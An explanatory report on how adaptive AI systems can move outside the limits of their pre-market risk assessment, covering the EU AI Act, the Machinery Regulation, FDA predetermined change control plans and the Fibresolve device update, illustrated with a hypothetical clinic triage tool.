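# AI systems that change after deployment: the limits set in the risk assessment, and what happens when they are exceeded

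## What the assessed limits are and how a system leaves them

An adaptive AI system is one whose behaviour can change after people have begun to use it. Some adaptive systems learn from the data they receive in use. Others change because somebody alters them. The provider (the organisation that supplies the system under its own name) may release a new version, or the deployer (the organisation that uses it) may change its settings or give it a new task. Most product-safety checks happen before a product reaches the market. They centre on a risk assessment, which the provider carries out on the system as it is at that point. If the system later changes, the assessment may no longer support the conclusions people still draw from it.

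### What a risk assessment covers

ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014), a guide from two international standards bodies for people who draft safety standards, defines a hazard as a potential source of harm and risk as the combination of the probability of that harm and its severity. The probability depends on how much people are exposed to the hazard, whether a hazardous event happens, and whether anyone can avoid or limit the harm.

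An assessor who follows the guide first identifies the people who will use the product or be affected by it, then its intended use and reasonably foreseeable misuse. The assessor then lists the hazards and estimates the risk from each. If a risk is too high, the assessor adds measures to reduce it (a safer design if possible, then guards, then warnings) and estimates it again, repeating this until the remaining risk is tolerable.

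EU legislators applied this scheme to high-risk systems in the AI Act, the Union's general law on AI. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview gives examples of such systems, including exam scoring, CV sorting, credit scoring and AI in robot-assisted surgery. The Act's definition of risk is almost word for word the ISO/IEC one (Osborne Clarke, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026, a law firm's copy of the Act with the July 2026 amendments). Article 9 requires the provider to test the system against metrics and thresholds set beforehand, and to judge the remaining risk acceptable. The provider largely decides how much risk is acceptable. The draft European standard, CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), requires providers to set objective criteria but specifies no acceptable level. Two providers of similar products could therefore set different limits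 and both document them properly.

Suppose a clinic buys a tool that sorts patients' messages by urgency. The provider tests it on several thousand old messages and finds that it misses fewer than 1 urgent message in 100. A nurse also reads every message by the end of the day, so the provider concludes that the risk is acceptable. That conclusion applies to one version of the tool, messages like those in the test, and a clinic where the nurse does read everything. If any of these changes, the conclusion might still be true, but the test no longer shows it. An ISO/IEC guide similarly cautions that the public often takes "safe" to mean protected from all hazards, when the guide uses it to mean protected from recognised hazards.

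### The assessed limits and their dimensions

The assessed limits, commonly called the "envelope", are the range of system behaviour, changes, uses and conditions that a risk assessment covered. An exceedance is any state in which the system, its use or its surroundings are outside that range. This means there is a gap in the evidence, but not necessarily that harm will follow. The system may even be safer than before, but nobody has checked whether it is.

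The limits are somewhat wider than the intended purpose, which is the use, context and conditions the provider specifies for the system. Article 9 also requires the provider to estimate the risks from reasonably foreseeable misuse, so a misuse that the provider foresaw and evaluated is within the limits.

In the EU, the instructions for use are the nearest thing to a written statement of the limits. Article 13(3) requires providers to include the intended purpose, the accuracy established by testing, any changes they determined in advance and the arrangements for human oversight. Where appropriate, they must also state how well the system performs for particular groups of people and what input data it needs. Tools, autonomy and safeguards are harder to find in that list, but they are prominent in *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a paper Schnurr wrote for the Centre on Regulation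 in Europe (CERRE), a research organisation. Schnurr sorts the changes that can alter a system's risk into four layers: the model itself, the system around it (external tools, data sources, standing instructions), safeguards such as filters, and the organisational arrangements for oversight. Together, the two lists give eight dimensions, which the table applies to the clinic's tool.

| Dimension | Inside the assessed limits | An exceedance |
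|---|---|---|
| Intended purpose | Ordering messages for a nurse to read | The clinic uses the scores to decide who gets an appointment |
| People affected | Adult patients | Parents write in about infants |
| Inputs | Typed messages in English | Automatic transcripts of phone calls |
| Performance | At most 1 urgent message in 100 missed | 3 in 100 missed |
| Permitted changes to the model | Quarterly retraining on the same kind of data | A different underlying model |
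| Tools and autonomy | Reading messages and writing a score | Cancelling appointments |
| Safeguards | A filter sends every mention of chest pain straight to a nurse | Somebody loosens the filter |
| Human oversight | A nurse reads every message the same day | The nurse reads only what the tool marks urgent |

Only the performance row has a numerical limit. For most of the others, there is no obvious way to measure how far outside the limits a system has gone, or how close to them it was last month. The limits also depend on one another. A miss rate of 1 in 100 was acceptable because a nurse would find the missed message within hours. Without the nurse, the same rate is still within its own limit but carries a much larger risk.

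### Four routes out

A system can leave its assessed limits by learning. If the clinic's tool learns from which messages the nurses open first, and the nurses first open whatever the tool put at the top, their behaviour reinforces its early mistakes. Article 15(4) of the AI Act requires providers of systems that keep learning to eliminate such feedback loops or reduce them as far as possible. Nobody decides on a particular day to make a change that happens through learning, and there may be no new version number to prompt a review.

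An update by the provider is easier to date. In one of Schnurr's examples, a vendor's product contains a general-purpose model, which can do a wide range of tasks and is built into many different systems. The vendor replaces that model with a newer one, and the product's accuracy changes markedly.

Deployers reconfigure AI systems and use them for new purposes. For example, a retailer might buy a tool to rank applicants for entry-level jobs and later use it to assess its own staff for promotion.

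The remaining way a system can leave its assessed limits is for its surroundings to change while the system itself is left alone. Schnurr describes a hospital ward alarm that takes its thresholds from surgical risk scores produced by another vendor's system. When that vendor recalibrates the scores, the alarm may receive inputs outside the range it was validated on, and its performance may fall.

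Statisticians divide changes of this last kind in two. Write *x* for an input and *y* for the correct output. The situations a system meets then have a joint distribution, which factors as

*p*(*x*, *y*) = *p*(*x*) · *p*(*y* | *x*).

In covariate shift, the mix of inputs, *p*(*x*), changes, while the relation between inputs and correct outputs, *p*(*y* | *x*), stays the same. In concept drift, *p*(*y* | *x*) changes.

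Covariate shift can push a system's error rate above its assessed limit even though every individual case still has the same right answer. Say the clinic's tool misses 0.5 per cent of urgent messages from patients under 65 and 3 per cent of those from older patients. At the time of testing, older patients sent a tenth of the urgent messages, so the overall miss rate was 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 3 = 0.75 per cent, under the ceiling of 1 per cent. Then a care home registers its residents with the clinic, and the older patients' share rises to four tenths. The overall miss rate doubles to 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 3 = 1.5 per cent, which is above the ceiling, although the tool's miss rate for each group has not changed.

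In concept drift, the correct response to the same input changes. When a new infection starts to circulate, a message about a mild cough and a lost sense of smell, which the nurse could once have left until the evening, now needs a reply within the hour. The incoming messages may look much as they did before, so a provider that only compares today's inputs with last year's could miss the drift entirely, because the evidence of it is in what later happens to the patients. Concept drift can also occur together with a change in the inputs, and in an epidemic it probably would.

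### From the Blue Guide to Article 3(23)

The idea that a product can outgrow its risk assessment comes from EU product law, where it settles a practical matter. When somebody alters a machine or an appliance already in use, does it count as a new product? If so, it needs a new conformity assessment, the procedure for showing that a product meets the legal requirements. Under the European Commission's *Blue Guide*, a notice of June 2022 on how to apply EU product rules, it counts as new when all of these conditions hold:

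1. the change affects the product's original performance, purpose or type, and the manufacturer did not foresee this in the initial risk assessment;
2. the nature of the hazard has changed, or the level of risk has increased;
3. somebody makes the product available on the market, or puts it into service where the relevant law covers that step.

The Commission applies the same test to software, but the new hazard or higher risk must result from the update. It wants authorities and businesses to judge each case on its facts. Software updates that cannot affect compliance may count as maintenance. So may a repair with a spare part that works better than the original, provided the product stays within the intended use and "range of performance" that its designers had in mind. This is the idea of assessed limits in an older setting, since the product may improve only within a range that somebody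 considered at the start. Anyone who makes a change that goes further takes on the manufacturer's duties, but need not repeat tests on aspects that the change did not affect.

Schnurr's rule of thumb for the same test adds that the change must require new protective measures. He also points out that the EU's new Machinery Regulation, which applies from January 2027, contains a similar definition and is binding, whereas the *Blue Guide* is only guidance.

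Article 3(23) of the AI Act defines a substantial modification as a change that occurs after the system has reached the market or entered service and that was "not foreseen or planned in the initial conformity assessment". The change must also either affect the system's compliance with the Act's requirements for high-risk systems or modify the intended purpose "for which the AI system has been assessed".

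Article 3(23) keeps some of the older test, notably the weight on what the provider foresaw, but drops the condition about risk. A change can therefore be substantial without increasing risk, and Schnurr observes that it could even take a system out of the high-risk class. For systems that continue to learn, Article 43(4) exempts changes that the provider determined in advance. Schnurr reads this exemption as covering only changes within the limits of the risk assessment, because "changes beyond that envelope could give rise to new risks".

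Exceedance covers more than substantial modification, and the difference matters most when the world changes around an unchanged system. The definition in Article 3(23) covers "a change to an AI system". The clinic's tool, with its 1.5 per cent miss rate, is outside its assessed limits, but nobody has modified it, so on a plain reading the definition does not apply. That leaves post-market monitoring, the provider's continuing collection and review of evidence about a system in use. Article 9 requires providers to feed the findings back into the risk assessment, which the Act treats as continuing throughout the system's life.

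None of these high-risk duties applies yet. They start on 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act, such as recruitment, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover, according to the law firm William Fry's briefing *EU Publishes Draft Guidelines on Classification of High-Risk AI Systems* (2026). The definition in Article 3(23) has therefore been applied very little in practice.

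### A risk that has grown and a hazard nobody listed

Either an increase in the level of risk or a change in the nature of the hazard is legally enough to meet the second condition in the Commission's *Blue Guide*, but the two call for very different responses.

At the clinic, a missed urgent message is a hazard on the provider's list. The risk can grow through each of ISO/IEC's elements of probability: more patients depend on the tool, the tool misses more urgent messages, or the nurse who would have caught the misses goes part-time. The harm can also be more severe if the new patients are frailer. In all these cases the provider can estimate the risk again, because it has a definition of a miss, a miss rate from before release and a ceiling to compare that rate with.

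Now suppose an update lets the tool cancel appointments it classifies as unnecessary. A patient writes that she is feeling better, and the tool cancels her follow-up scan for cancer. Nobody listed this hazard, because the tool could not change the calendar when the provider assessed it. The provider has therefore not estimated its probability, set a ceiling for it or taken any measure against it. The miss rate for urgent messages could still stay low. The total risk in the provider's file is the same as before, so the new hazard in effect counts as zero.

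It is not always clear whether a hazard is new. If parents begin to write in about infants, that could count as a known hazard reaching more vulnerable people, or as a new hazard, since a sick infant may have symptoms the provider never considered. The answer depends largely on how finely the assessor divided the list of hazards.

### Where the disagreement lies

There are four competing views on how to govern systems that can leave their assessed limits. The most cautious is that the provider should keep the system fixed and reassess it at every significant change. A second group would have the provider describe and assess a range of changes before release, and then make them without a new assessment. A third doubts that a check before release can be relied on so heavily, and favours continued monitoring with reassessment at intervals. For systems with no fixed purpose, some would limit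 the uses and capabilities instead, much as engineers confine a driverless car to the roads and weather in its operational design domain. The choice between these views depends largely on three questions of fact: whether anyone can write the limits down before deployment, whether monitoring can detect that a system has exceeded them before it does harm, and whether small changes carry only small risks.

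## The case for keeping the system fixed and reassessing every significant change

A test result applies only to the version of a system that was tested. The clinic's provider found that its tool missed fewer than 1 urgent message in 100. If the tool then learns from the nurses for a month, it becomes a different tool, which the provider has not tested. The old figure may still be about right, but only if the change had little effect, and nobody can know that without repeating the test. On the most cautious of the four views, the provider should therefore freeze the system at release and reassess it before every significant change.

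Freezing the tool also gives evidence time to build up. Suppose the clinic receives 50 urgent messages a week and the tool retrains itself every weekend, so each version handles only 50 before it is replaced. If a version's true miss rate is 2 per cent, twice the ceiling, the chance that it misses none of them is 0.98⁵⁰, or about 36 per cent. At 1 per cent, the chance is about 61 per cent. A week without a miss is therefore weak evidence that the version is within its limit. A frozen tool would handle 2,600 urgent messages in a year, and the provider would expect 26 misses at a 1 per cent rate and 52 at 2 per cent. If the clinic records its misses, the provider could hardly overlook that difference.

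A frozen version is also easier to investigate after an accident. If the tool puts a patient with a heart attack at the bottom of the queue, an investigator can send the same message to the same version and see what happens. If the tool has retrained, the version that made the mistake may no longer exist unless somebody kept a copy. Responsibility is also clearer, because whoever released the frozen version is answerable for it. With a self-learning tool, the nurses who taught it to make errors may not have known they were training it.

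### What the Machinery Regulation lets a machine learn

EU machinery law comes close to this view for the parts of a machine that protect people. The Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*, applies from 20 January 2027. (Some documents still give 14 January, the date before a correction listed by IBF Solutions, a compliance-software firm.) The Regulation covers software that performs a safety function, meaning one that reduces a risk and whose failure could increase it, such as stopping a robot arm when a person comes near.

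The manufacturer, who is usually the provider in the AI Act's terms, must start the risk assessment by determining the limits of the machine. If the machine's behaviour can change by itself, the assessment must include hazards that are foreseeable at the time of sale as "an intended evolution of its fully or partially self-evolving behaviour or logic". The European Union adds in a recital, an explanatory paragraph before the articles, that the assessment should also address foreseen software updates. A manufacturer that designs a robot to learn new ways of gripping must therefore consider what could go wrong with them. But the duty covers only evolution that is both intended and foreseeable, so it does not cover behaviour that nobody planned.

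The rules on control systems in section 1.2.1 of Annex III do more to limit unplanned behaviour. The manufacturer must establish the limits of the safety functions in its risk assessment. Neither the machine nor its operators may then modify the settings or rules in ways that could lead to a hazardous situation, "including during the machinery or related product learning phase".

Suppose a robot arm stops whenever a person comes within a metre, and its software learns that workers nearly always step aside. Cutting the distance to half a metre would save time but might injure somebody, so the Regulation requires the manufacturer to make that change impossible. It still allows the arm to learn a quicker way to stack boxes if this creates no hazard. But a manufacturer that lets a safety function learn has to rule out every hazardous modification the function might make. That would be very hard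 to do for a neural network, so the obvious way to avoid the problem is to freeze the function.

Under the same section, control systems with self-evolving behaviour must not make the machine act beyond its "defined task and movement space", and it must be possible to correct the machine at all times. The Regulation also supports the kind of investigation that a fixed version makes easier. Control systems must allow for a log of uploaded safety software versions, kept for five years after each upload. Where the behaviour is self-evolving, data on safety-related decisions must be available for a year.

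Mahler (2024), in *Smart Robotics in the EU Legal Framework*, interprets the limit on task and movement space as a response to the worry that a robot's self-taught behaviour might go beyond the initial risk assessment. He doubts the limit will be simple to apply, because the user, not the manufacturer, typically decides what a robot does and where, and may change both often. A new arm or hand might also require a larger space. Mahler leaves these problems to future technical standards. Until those exist, a manufacturer can keep the assessment much smaller by defining the space narrowly, but the robot will be less useful.

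The Regulation's test for reassessment is narrow. As under the *Blue Guide*, a substantial modification is an unforeseen change that creates a new hazard or increases a risk. Under the Regulation, it must also require either new guards or protective devices that entail changes to the safety control system, or extra measures for stability or mechanical strength. These measures are better suited to mechanical changes, such as fitting a heavier motor, than to retraining a model. Suppose an update makes the robot's person detector miss more people in dark clothing, and the fix is to retrain it. The update increases the risk, but on a plain reading it is not a substantial modification, because the fix involves no new guards or strengthening. The Machinery Regulation Editorial Group's *Status report following Editorial Group meeting on 09.04.2026* (2026) describes "slow progress" on this topic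 in the official guide to the Regulation.

In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) changed how the Machinery Regulation relates to the AI Act. The AI Act's high-risk requirements will no longer apply directly to a system just because it performs a safety function in a machine. Instead, the Commission must write corresponding requirements into Annex III of the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. According to *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act*, a website's guide to the amendments, these must reflect the AI Act's articles on post-market monitoring and serious incident reporting, among others. The amendments do not change the Machinery Regulation's wording on self-evolving behaviour. From January 2027 until the new requirements apply, that wording will be the Regulation's main control on machines that learn.

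### Whether a frozen model is "self-evolving"

Part A of Annex I to the Regulation lists safety components and embedded systems that rely on machine learning to perform a safety function and whose behaviour is "fully or partially self-evolving". Manufacturers of products in Part A must involve a notified body, an independent organisation that assesses products under EU law. Nearly all machine-learning models change a great deal during training, but most stop changing before they go on sale. Because the Regulation does not define self-evolving behaviour, it is unclear whether Part A covers these models.

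*Die neue Maschinen-Verordnung* (2026), a set of slides from the Austrian trade association Metalltechnische Industrie, cites recital 55 and says that fully trained AI does not count as self-evolving. *Self-Evolving Behaviour in Machinery*, from the testing and certification company Intertek, takes the opposite view. In an article published by Cristal Standards (2025), Pierrick Balaire argues that the risk comes from behaviour a system learned rather than received as explicit rules, and that such behaviour is just as hard to predict once training has stopped. On his reading, even a "frozen" neural network counts. The trade association and Intertek both have an interest in the answer, since manufacturers would have to pay for the extra assessments and Intertek sells assurance services for AI.

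Recital 55 does not settle the matter. Gorenflos López (2025) quotes it in full in *Regulierte Intelligenz*, a presentation for the German machinery association VDMA. The recital reserves third-party assessment for self-evolving systems and exempts software that cannot learn or evolve and is programmed only to carry out certain automated functions. A frozen model can no longer learn, which favours the Austrian reading, but "programmed to carry out certain functions" poorly describes a network that learned its rules from examples. Gorenflos López notes that many gradations are possible between the two extremes.

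The narrow reading seems closer to the ordinary meaning of "self-evolving", and it fits Annex III, where the evolution happens during the product's life. Balaire's argument better supports changing the law than reading it his way. Still, a manufacturer would be unwise to rely on either reading yet. Even a finished chapter of the guide would not bind the courts, and the experts drafting the guide held such a "wide variety of positions" on AI safety functions that the leader of their subgroup wrote a base text for everyone to comment on. The Commission's expert group endorsed four other chapters on 5 November 2026, but the editorial group had still not agreed on this one in October, according to IBF Solutions' *Guide to application of the Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*.

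Freezing is more attractive if frozen models fall outside Part A, because a manufacturer could then avoid one ground for compulsory outside assessment by switching learning off before sale. In the short run this may make little difference for some products, such as devices that detect people, which are in Part B of the same annex anyway. According to the minutes of the European Commission's *10th meeting of the Commission Expert Group on Machinery* (2026), the manufacturer of a Part B product may certify it without a notified body only by fully applying harmonised standards (official technical standards that match the legal requirements) that cover everything relevant. Participants at that meeting in April were worried that the existing standards covered AI only in part.

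### Medicine and aviation

Manufacturers often sell AI medical devices in the EU with a static, or "locked", model, although no rule requires this. Freyer, Cobbaert and colleagues (2026), in *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation*, attribute the practice to the paperwork and cost of reassessment. An update may count as a significant change under medical-device law, or as a substantial modification under the AI Act, and so require a new conformity assessment. Because manufacturers lock devices largely to avoid this expense, the practice is poor evidence that locked devices are safer.

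A locked model can also be part of a system that keeps changing. Freyer and colleagues mention medical AI agents that query databases such as PubMed, the index of biomedical research. The model inside such an agent could stay the same while its advice changed as it retrieved new papers. To keep the advice from changing, the provider would also have to freeze the database, which would leave doctors with advice based on old research.

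The July 2026 amendments neither allow nor forbid an aircraft component to learn after approval. They require the Commission to take the AI Act's high-risk requirements into account when it makes rules about AI safety components under seven articles of the EU's civil aviation regulation. Those requirements include a duty to control feedback loops in systems that keep learning, so the AI Act at least provides for the possibility that some high-risk systems will do so. Aviation also keeps its own conformity assessment procedures, and any rule the Commission makes about these components would have to work through them.

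### A model that stays the same while the world moves

The main objection to freezing is that a fixed model becomes less accurate. Freyer and colleagues name three causes in medicine: changes in the patients, in clinical practice, and in the conditions under which staff take measurements. Each can gradually reduce a static model's accuracy, and an adaptive model might compensate. The clinic's tool got worse because its patients changed when the care home registered its residents.

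The seriousness of the objection depends on how fast the decline is, and Freyer and colleagues give no figures for that. They describe the decline as a general tendency in a commentary on law reform and do not present measurements of particular devices. One of them works for Philips, which makes medical equipment and would benefit from easier updates. The mechanism is hard to doubt, but it does not follow that every locked model needs replacing within one year or even five.

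How fast the tool gets worse matters because a replacement takes time to assess. Let *m* be the miss rate at release, *c* the ceiling, and *r* the monthly rise in the miss rate, assumed steady. The tool reaches its ceiling after (*c* − *m*)/*r* months. If a new assessment takes *L* months, the provider must submit a replacement *L* months before then. Suppose the clinic's tool starts at 0.75 per cent, with a ceiling of 1 per cent, and gets worse by 0.01 percentage points a month. It reaches the ceiling after 25 months, so if an assessment takes eight months, the provider has 17 months to prepare a replacement. If the tool gets worse by 0.05 percentage points a month, it reaches the ceiling after five months, and the assessment would finish three months too late even if the provider submitted a replacement on the day of release.

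The care home's arrival was a sudden change that no schedule could have allowed for. The provider could quickly adjust the tool to give more weight to older patients' symptoms, but that might itself be a significant change and have to wait for an assessment. Until then, the clinic has a tool with a known fault. A defender of the cautious view would probably recommend that the clinic stop using the tool or have a nurse read older patients' messages first. Both options are safe enough, but the clinic would lose some or all of the benefit for which it bought the tool.

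### What it costs to replace a frozen model

Defenders of freezing the system reply that a provider can replace an ageing model, as long as the new one passes an assessment first. This has advantages over continuous learning because the provider can test the old and new versions on the same cases before anyone relies on the new one, and can go back to the old one if something goes wrong.

The cost of reassessment is harder to establish. Freyer and colleagues report that the overlap between medical-device law and the AI Act has made approval more expensive and notified bodies' reviews longer. Manufacturers have told researchers that the requirements led them to cancel or delay launches, withdraw products from the EU and, in some cases, consider leaving the market. These are the manufacturers' own accounts, and they concern device regulation as a whole, so they do not show what it costs to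 reassess one updated model.

Several rules for machinery require less than a complete reassessment. One, like the *Blue Guide*'s, exempts the unaffected machines in an assembly from repeat tests. If a machine contains an embedded self-evolving system, the notified body assesses only that system, according to the European Co-ordination of Notified Bodies for Machinery's *Horizontal Recommendation for Use Sheets (RfUs)* (2026). Under the same guidance, a notified body issues a type-examination certificate after examining a sample of the product, and the certificate is valid for at most five years. A manufacturer that relies on one therefore faces some reassessment in any case. About 98 per cent of companies in the sector are small or medium-sized, and EU legislators ask notified bodies to consider lower fees for them, which suggests that the legislators expected the fees to be a burden.

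Whatever the exact price, a fixed charge for each assessment encourages providers to update less often. Suppose an assessment costs *F*, and each month that a model ages adds *h* to the monthly cost of its errors. A provider that replaces the model every *T* months pays *F*/*T* a month for assessments and on average *hT*/2 for errors. The total is lowest when

*T* = √(2*F*/*h*).

If assessments become four times as expensive, the best interval between updates doubles, and patients spend longer with an older model. The actual interval would probably be longer still, because patients suffer much of the harm from errors while the provider pays for most of the assessment. Providers would also have a reason to save up many changes for one large update, which is harder to assess than a small one.

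The cautious view is most convincing where the surroundings change slowly and a mistake could be severe, as with the safety functions of an industrial robot. It is much less convincing for a tool whose inputs change every few months. For medical devices, the Commission proposed in December 2025 that manufacturers could describe certain later changes in a change control plan, submit it with the original application, and make those changes without a new authorisation.

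## The case for approving a range of changes in advance

A provider often knows before release roughly how it will change a system. The clinic's provider expects to retrain its tool every quarter on new messages, so it can decide in advance how to test each retrained version and what result would stop a release. If an assessor examines this plan together with the first version, later versions that follow the plan are within the assessed limits, and the provider can release them without a new assessment. Such a change is called a predetermined change.

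The assessor in effect approves a procedure for changing the system as well as the system itself. The clinic's provider might propose to retrain only on typed messages in English from adult patients. Each new version could miss at most 1 in 100 urgent messages in a set kept aside for testing, both overall and among patients over 65. By agreeing, the assessor accepts that any version retrained this way that passes the test will carry an acceptable risk. That may be wrong if the test is poor. For example, if the test set contains few messages from care homes, a version could pass and still do badly on them.

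The main benefit of advance approval is speed. If a tool gets worse quickly enough to reach its ceiling in five months, an eight-month reassessment finishes too late. If the provider could test a new version in one month under an approved plan, it could replace the tool every quarter and stay below the ceiling. Each update would also cost less, so the provider would have less reason to update rarely.

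Prior approval also commits the provider to a pass mark before it sees any results. A provider that has spent a year on an update has a strong motive to accept a slightly worse score. If the pass mark is in an approved plan, the provider cannot lower it without going back to the regulator.

### How the US scheme developed

The most developed scheme of this kind covers medical devices in the United States. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) evaluates a device at one point in time and expects it to stay largely the same, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026). After a significant change, the manufacturer generally has to make another submission. The FDA has authorised about 1,450 AI-enabled devices, most of them through the 510(k) route for moderate-risk devices. Under this route, the manufacturer shows that its device is substantially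 equivalent to one already legally on sale.

In April 2019 the FDA published a discussion paper proposing a "predetermined change control plan" (PCCP). The plan lists the changes a manufacturer intends to make to a device, how it will test each one, and how each is expected to affect risk. Congress put the idea into law in December 2022 as section 515C of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. Under that section, a manufacturer can make a change without a new submission if the change is consistent with a plan that the FDA has approved or cleared. The device must stay within its intended use and remain safe and effective. The FDA may also set performance requirements and require the manufacturer to notify people if the device does not work as the plan intended.

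The FDA's webinar *Final Guidance* (2025) explains that Section 515C applies to all types of device and that manufacturers are not required to have a change control plan. The agency's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), issued in December 2024 after a draft in April 2023, sets out what a plan for an AI device should contain. These recommendations are not binding, but a manufacturer must follow its plan once the FDA has authorised it.

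The FDA reissued the guidance on 18 August 2025, according to the law firm Knobbe Martens. *RA/QA News Roll*, by the consultancy The FDA Group (2025), reports that the agency removed references to the Biden administration's AI policy. The 2024 text had cited that administration's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, for example. The current version, the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), keeps the same three-part plan. *AI as health care*, by Hogan Lovells lawyers Scott, Prebula and Kontos, reports that the agency's priorities for 2026 also include final guidance on such plans for medical devices in general.

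### The three parts of a plan

In the first part, the description of modifications, the manufacturer lists each change it intends to make and the reason for it. The FDA recommends a limited number of specific changes that the manufacturer can test. They might include:

- retraining the model on more data of the same kind to improve its accuracy;
- accepting new inputs, such as images from another make of camera or the patient's age;
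- improving performance for a particular group within the patients the device already serves.

A plan cannot include a change of intended use. The FDA also thinks most changes to a device's indications, meaning the conditions and patients it is for, would be too hard to judge in advance.

In the second part, the modification protocol, the manufacturer explains how it will collect and manage data, retrain the model, evaluate the result and deliver the update to users for every change. It must keep the test data away from the people developing the model, and the test data should generally come from different hospitals than the training data. The protocol also states the acceptance criteria, meaning the results a new version must achieve before release.

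The FDA wants the manufacturer to compare each new version with both the previous version and the original device. Suppose the clinic's provider compared each version only with the previous one and allowed the miss rate to rise by up to 0.2 percentage points each time. Five updates could all pass while the rate rose from 0.75 to 1.75 per cent. If every version must also stay within 0.2 points of the original, the rate cannot exceed 0.95 per cent on the same test.

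In the third part, the impact assessment, the manufacturer weighs the benefits and risks of each change, compared with a device that has none of them. It also explains how the changes affect one another and what happens if it makes them all. Because the manufacturer can leave out any change in its plan, a plan with three changes allows 2³ = 8 versions of the device, and a plan with ten allows 1,024. No manufacturer could test all of those in advance, which is a good reason to keep plans short. As a second safeguard, the protocol requires the manufacturer to test each version it actually makes.

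### Automatic and site-specific changes

A plan can include changes that software makes automatically, without a person reviewing each one. The FDA says it will consider such plans but regards them as more complex. It suggests that manufacturers set clear boundaries on what automatic updates can do, and advises them to discuss the details with the agency before applying. This is more permissive than the cautious approach of freezing the software, but the FDA does not promise to accept any particular form of continuous learning.

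Plans can also allow a device to change differently at different hospitals or for individual patients. The manufacturer must then explain which local conditions justify a change, and the labelling should describe the version each user has.

Local changes are attractive because patients and equipment vary, but they are harder to test. Suppose the clinic's tool adapts to each clinic separately. To show with 95 per cent confidence that a local version misses fewer than 1 urgent message in 100, the provider would need to test it on at least 299 urgent messages without a single miss, since 0.99²⁹⁹ is just under 5 per cent. A clinic that receives 50 urgent messages a week would need six weeks to collect them, and the provider could not use any of them for training. Even a version with a true miss rate of 0.75 per cent would pass only about one time in ten. To pass good versions more often, the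 provider would have to allow a few misses and collect many more messages. It could pool messages from a hundred clinics to test one shared version, but that would not show how well each local version works.

### When a change fails its tests or falls outside the plan

The manufacturer first checks whether the change is in the description of modifications, and then whether it has followed the protocol and met the acceptance criteria. The table shows what the FDA expects in each case.

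| Situation | What the manufacturer does |
|---|---|
| The change is in the plan and passes its tests | Releases it and records it, with no new submission |
| The change is in the plan but fails its tests, and the manufacturer cannot resolve the failure | Records the failure and does not make the change |
| The change is in the plan but the manufacturer used a different method | Will probably need a new submission before release |
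| The change is not in the plan | Applies the ordinary rules, which require a new submission if the change is significant |
| The manufacturer wants to alter the plan itself | Generally makes a new submission |

A manufacturer may repeat a failed test only if it finds that the cause had nothing to do with the plan, such as a fault in the test equipment. Without this restriction, the manufacturer could keep testing a bad version until it passed by luck. A version with a 5 per cent chance of passing each test has about a 14 per cent chance (1 − 0.95³) of passing at least one of three independent tests. The restriction depends on the manufacturer's own analysis of what went wrong, but an inspector should be able to check that analysis against the manufacturer's records.

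A manufacturer that departs from its plan may be breaking the law. The FDA would generally treat the device as "adulterated and misbranded" and could ask a court to stop its sale or have it seized. A version may pass its tests but perform badly in use. The FDA expects manufacturers to monitor for this and asks whether they can return devices to an earlier version.

One of the FDA's hypothetical examples is software for intensive care units that sounds an alarm when a patient becomes unstable. The manufacturer plans to retrain the model on more data to reduce false alarms. The retrained model must produce significantly fewer false alarms, and its sensitivity (the share of unstable patients it detects) must stay within a set margin of the original's. In the first scenario, the new model meets both criteria, so the manufacturer updates the labelling, tells users about the change and releases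 the model without a new submission.

In the second scenario, the retrained model has the same false alarm rate and sensitivity as before, but the manufacturer notices that it can now predict instability before it begins. To add this to the device's indications, the manufacturer needs a new submission, because the plan contains no method for testing predictions. The new ability could introduce a new hazard, since doctors might respond to an early alarm by treating a patient who would have stayed stable. Neither the false alarm rate nor the sensitivity in the plan would measure how often that happened.

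### Fibresolve, an update made under a plan

Fibresolve, made by the US company IMVARIA, analyses chest CT scans to help doctors diagnose idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a scarring of the lungs with no known cause. The FDA authorised it in 2024, together with a change control plan. Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues describe the first update under that plan in *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* (2026). At least one of them is affiliated with IMVARIA.

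The first version used only the scan. Version 2 combines the original neural network with a second model, which also takes the patient's age, sex and forced vital capacity (how much air the patient can breathe out after a full breath). If any of these are missing, the system uses version 1. Users still receive the same kind of answer, but IMVARIA made large changes inside the device, including to its architecture. A plan can evidently allow fairly large technical changes as long as the purpose stays the same.

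The researchers ran both versions on the 300 patients, 83 of whom had the disease, from the study that had supported the original authorisation. Version 2 needed a sensitivity above 30 per cent and a specificity (the share of patients without the disease whom it correctly clears) above 80 per cent. It also had to be "non-inferior" to version 1 on both measures, meaning the data had to rule out a loss of 10 percentage points or more.

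| Measure, all 300 patients | Version 1 | Version 2 | Difference in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 41.0% | 44.6% | +3.6 (−1.2 to +9.1) |
| Specificity | 86.6% | 88.0% | +1.4 (−0.5 to +3.7) |

Version 2 met the criteria, but the evidence that it is better than version 1 is weak. The two versions disagreed on about 10 of the 300 patients, and the published percentages imply that version 2 was right on 8 of those. If the versions were equally good, a split at least that uneven would occur by chance about 11 per cent of the time. Among the 137 patients with the high-quality scans for which Fibresolve is intended, version 2 found 23 of the 40 with the disease and version 1 found 22. The researchers describe the improvement as modest and not statistically significant. In patients with well-preserved lung function, each version detected only 11.8 per cent of cases.

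The 30 per cent threshold was stricter than it looks because the result had to be significantly above it. On a one-sided test at the 5 per cent level, a version would have to find at least 33 of the 83 patients with the disease, only one fewer than version 1 found. The 10-point margin alone would have allowed a larger loss. The two criteria do not require the new version to be better, but together they seem reasonable for an update meant to preserve performance.

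The choice of test patients is a bigger concern. Using the same 300 people makes the comparison between versions precise, because any difference in results must come from the software. But developers who test repeatedly on the same patients may gradually learn what scores well on them, even if they never train the software on their data. The FDA asks manufacturers how they will prevent this. It also asks how they will add newer data so that results reflect current patients and care, and these patients' records date from 2005 to 2018. The study supports the claim that version 2 is about as good as version 1, but it is much weaker evidence of how well either version works on patients in 2026. An independent set of recent scans would help with both problems.

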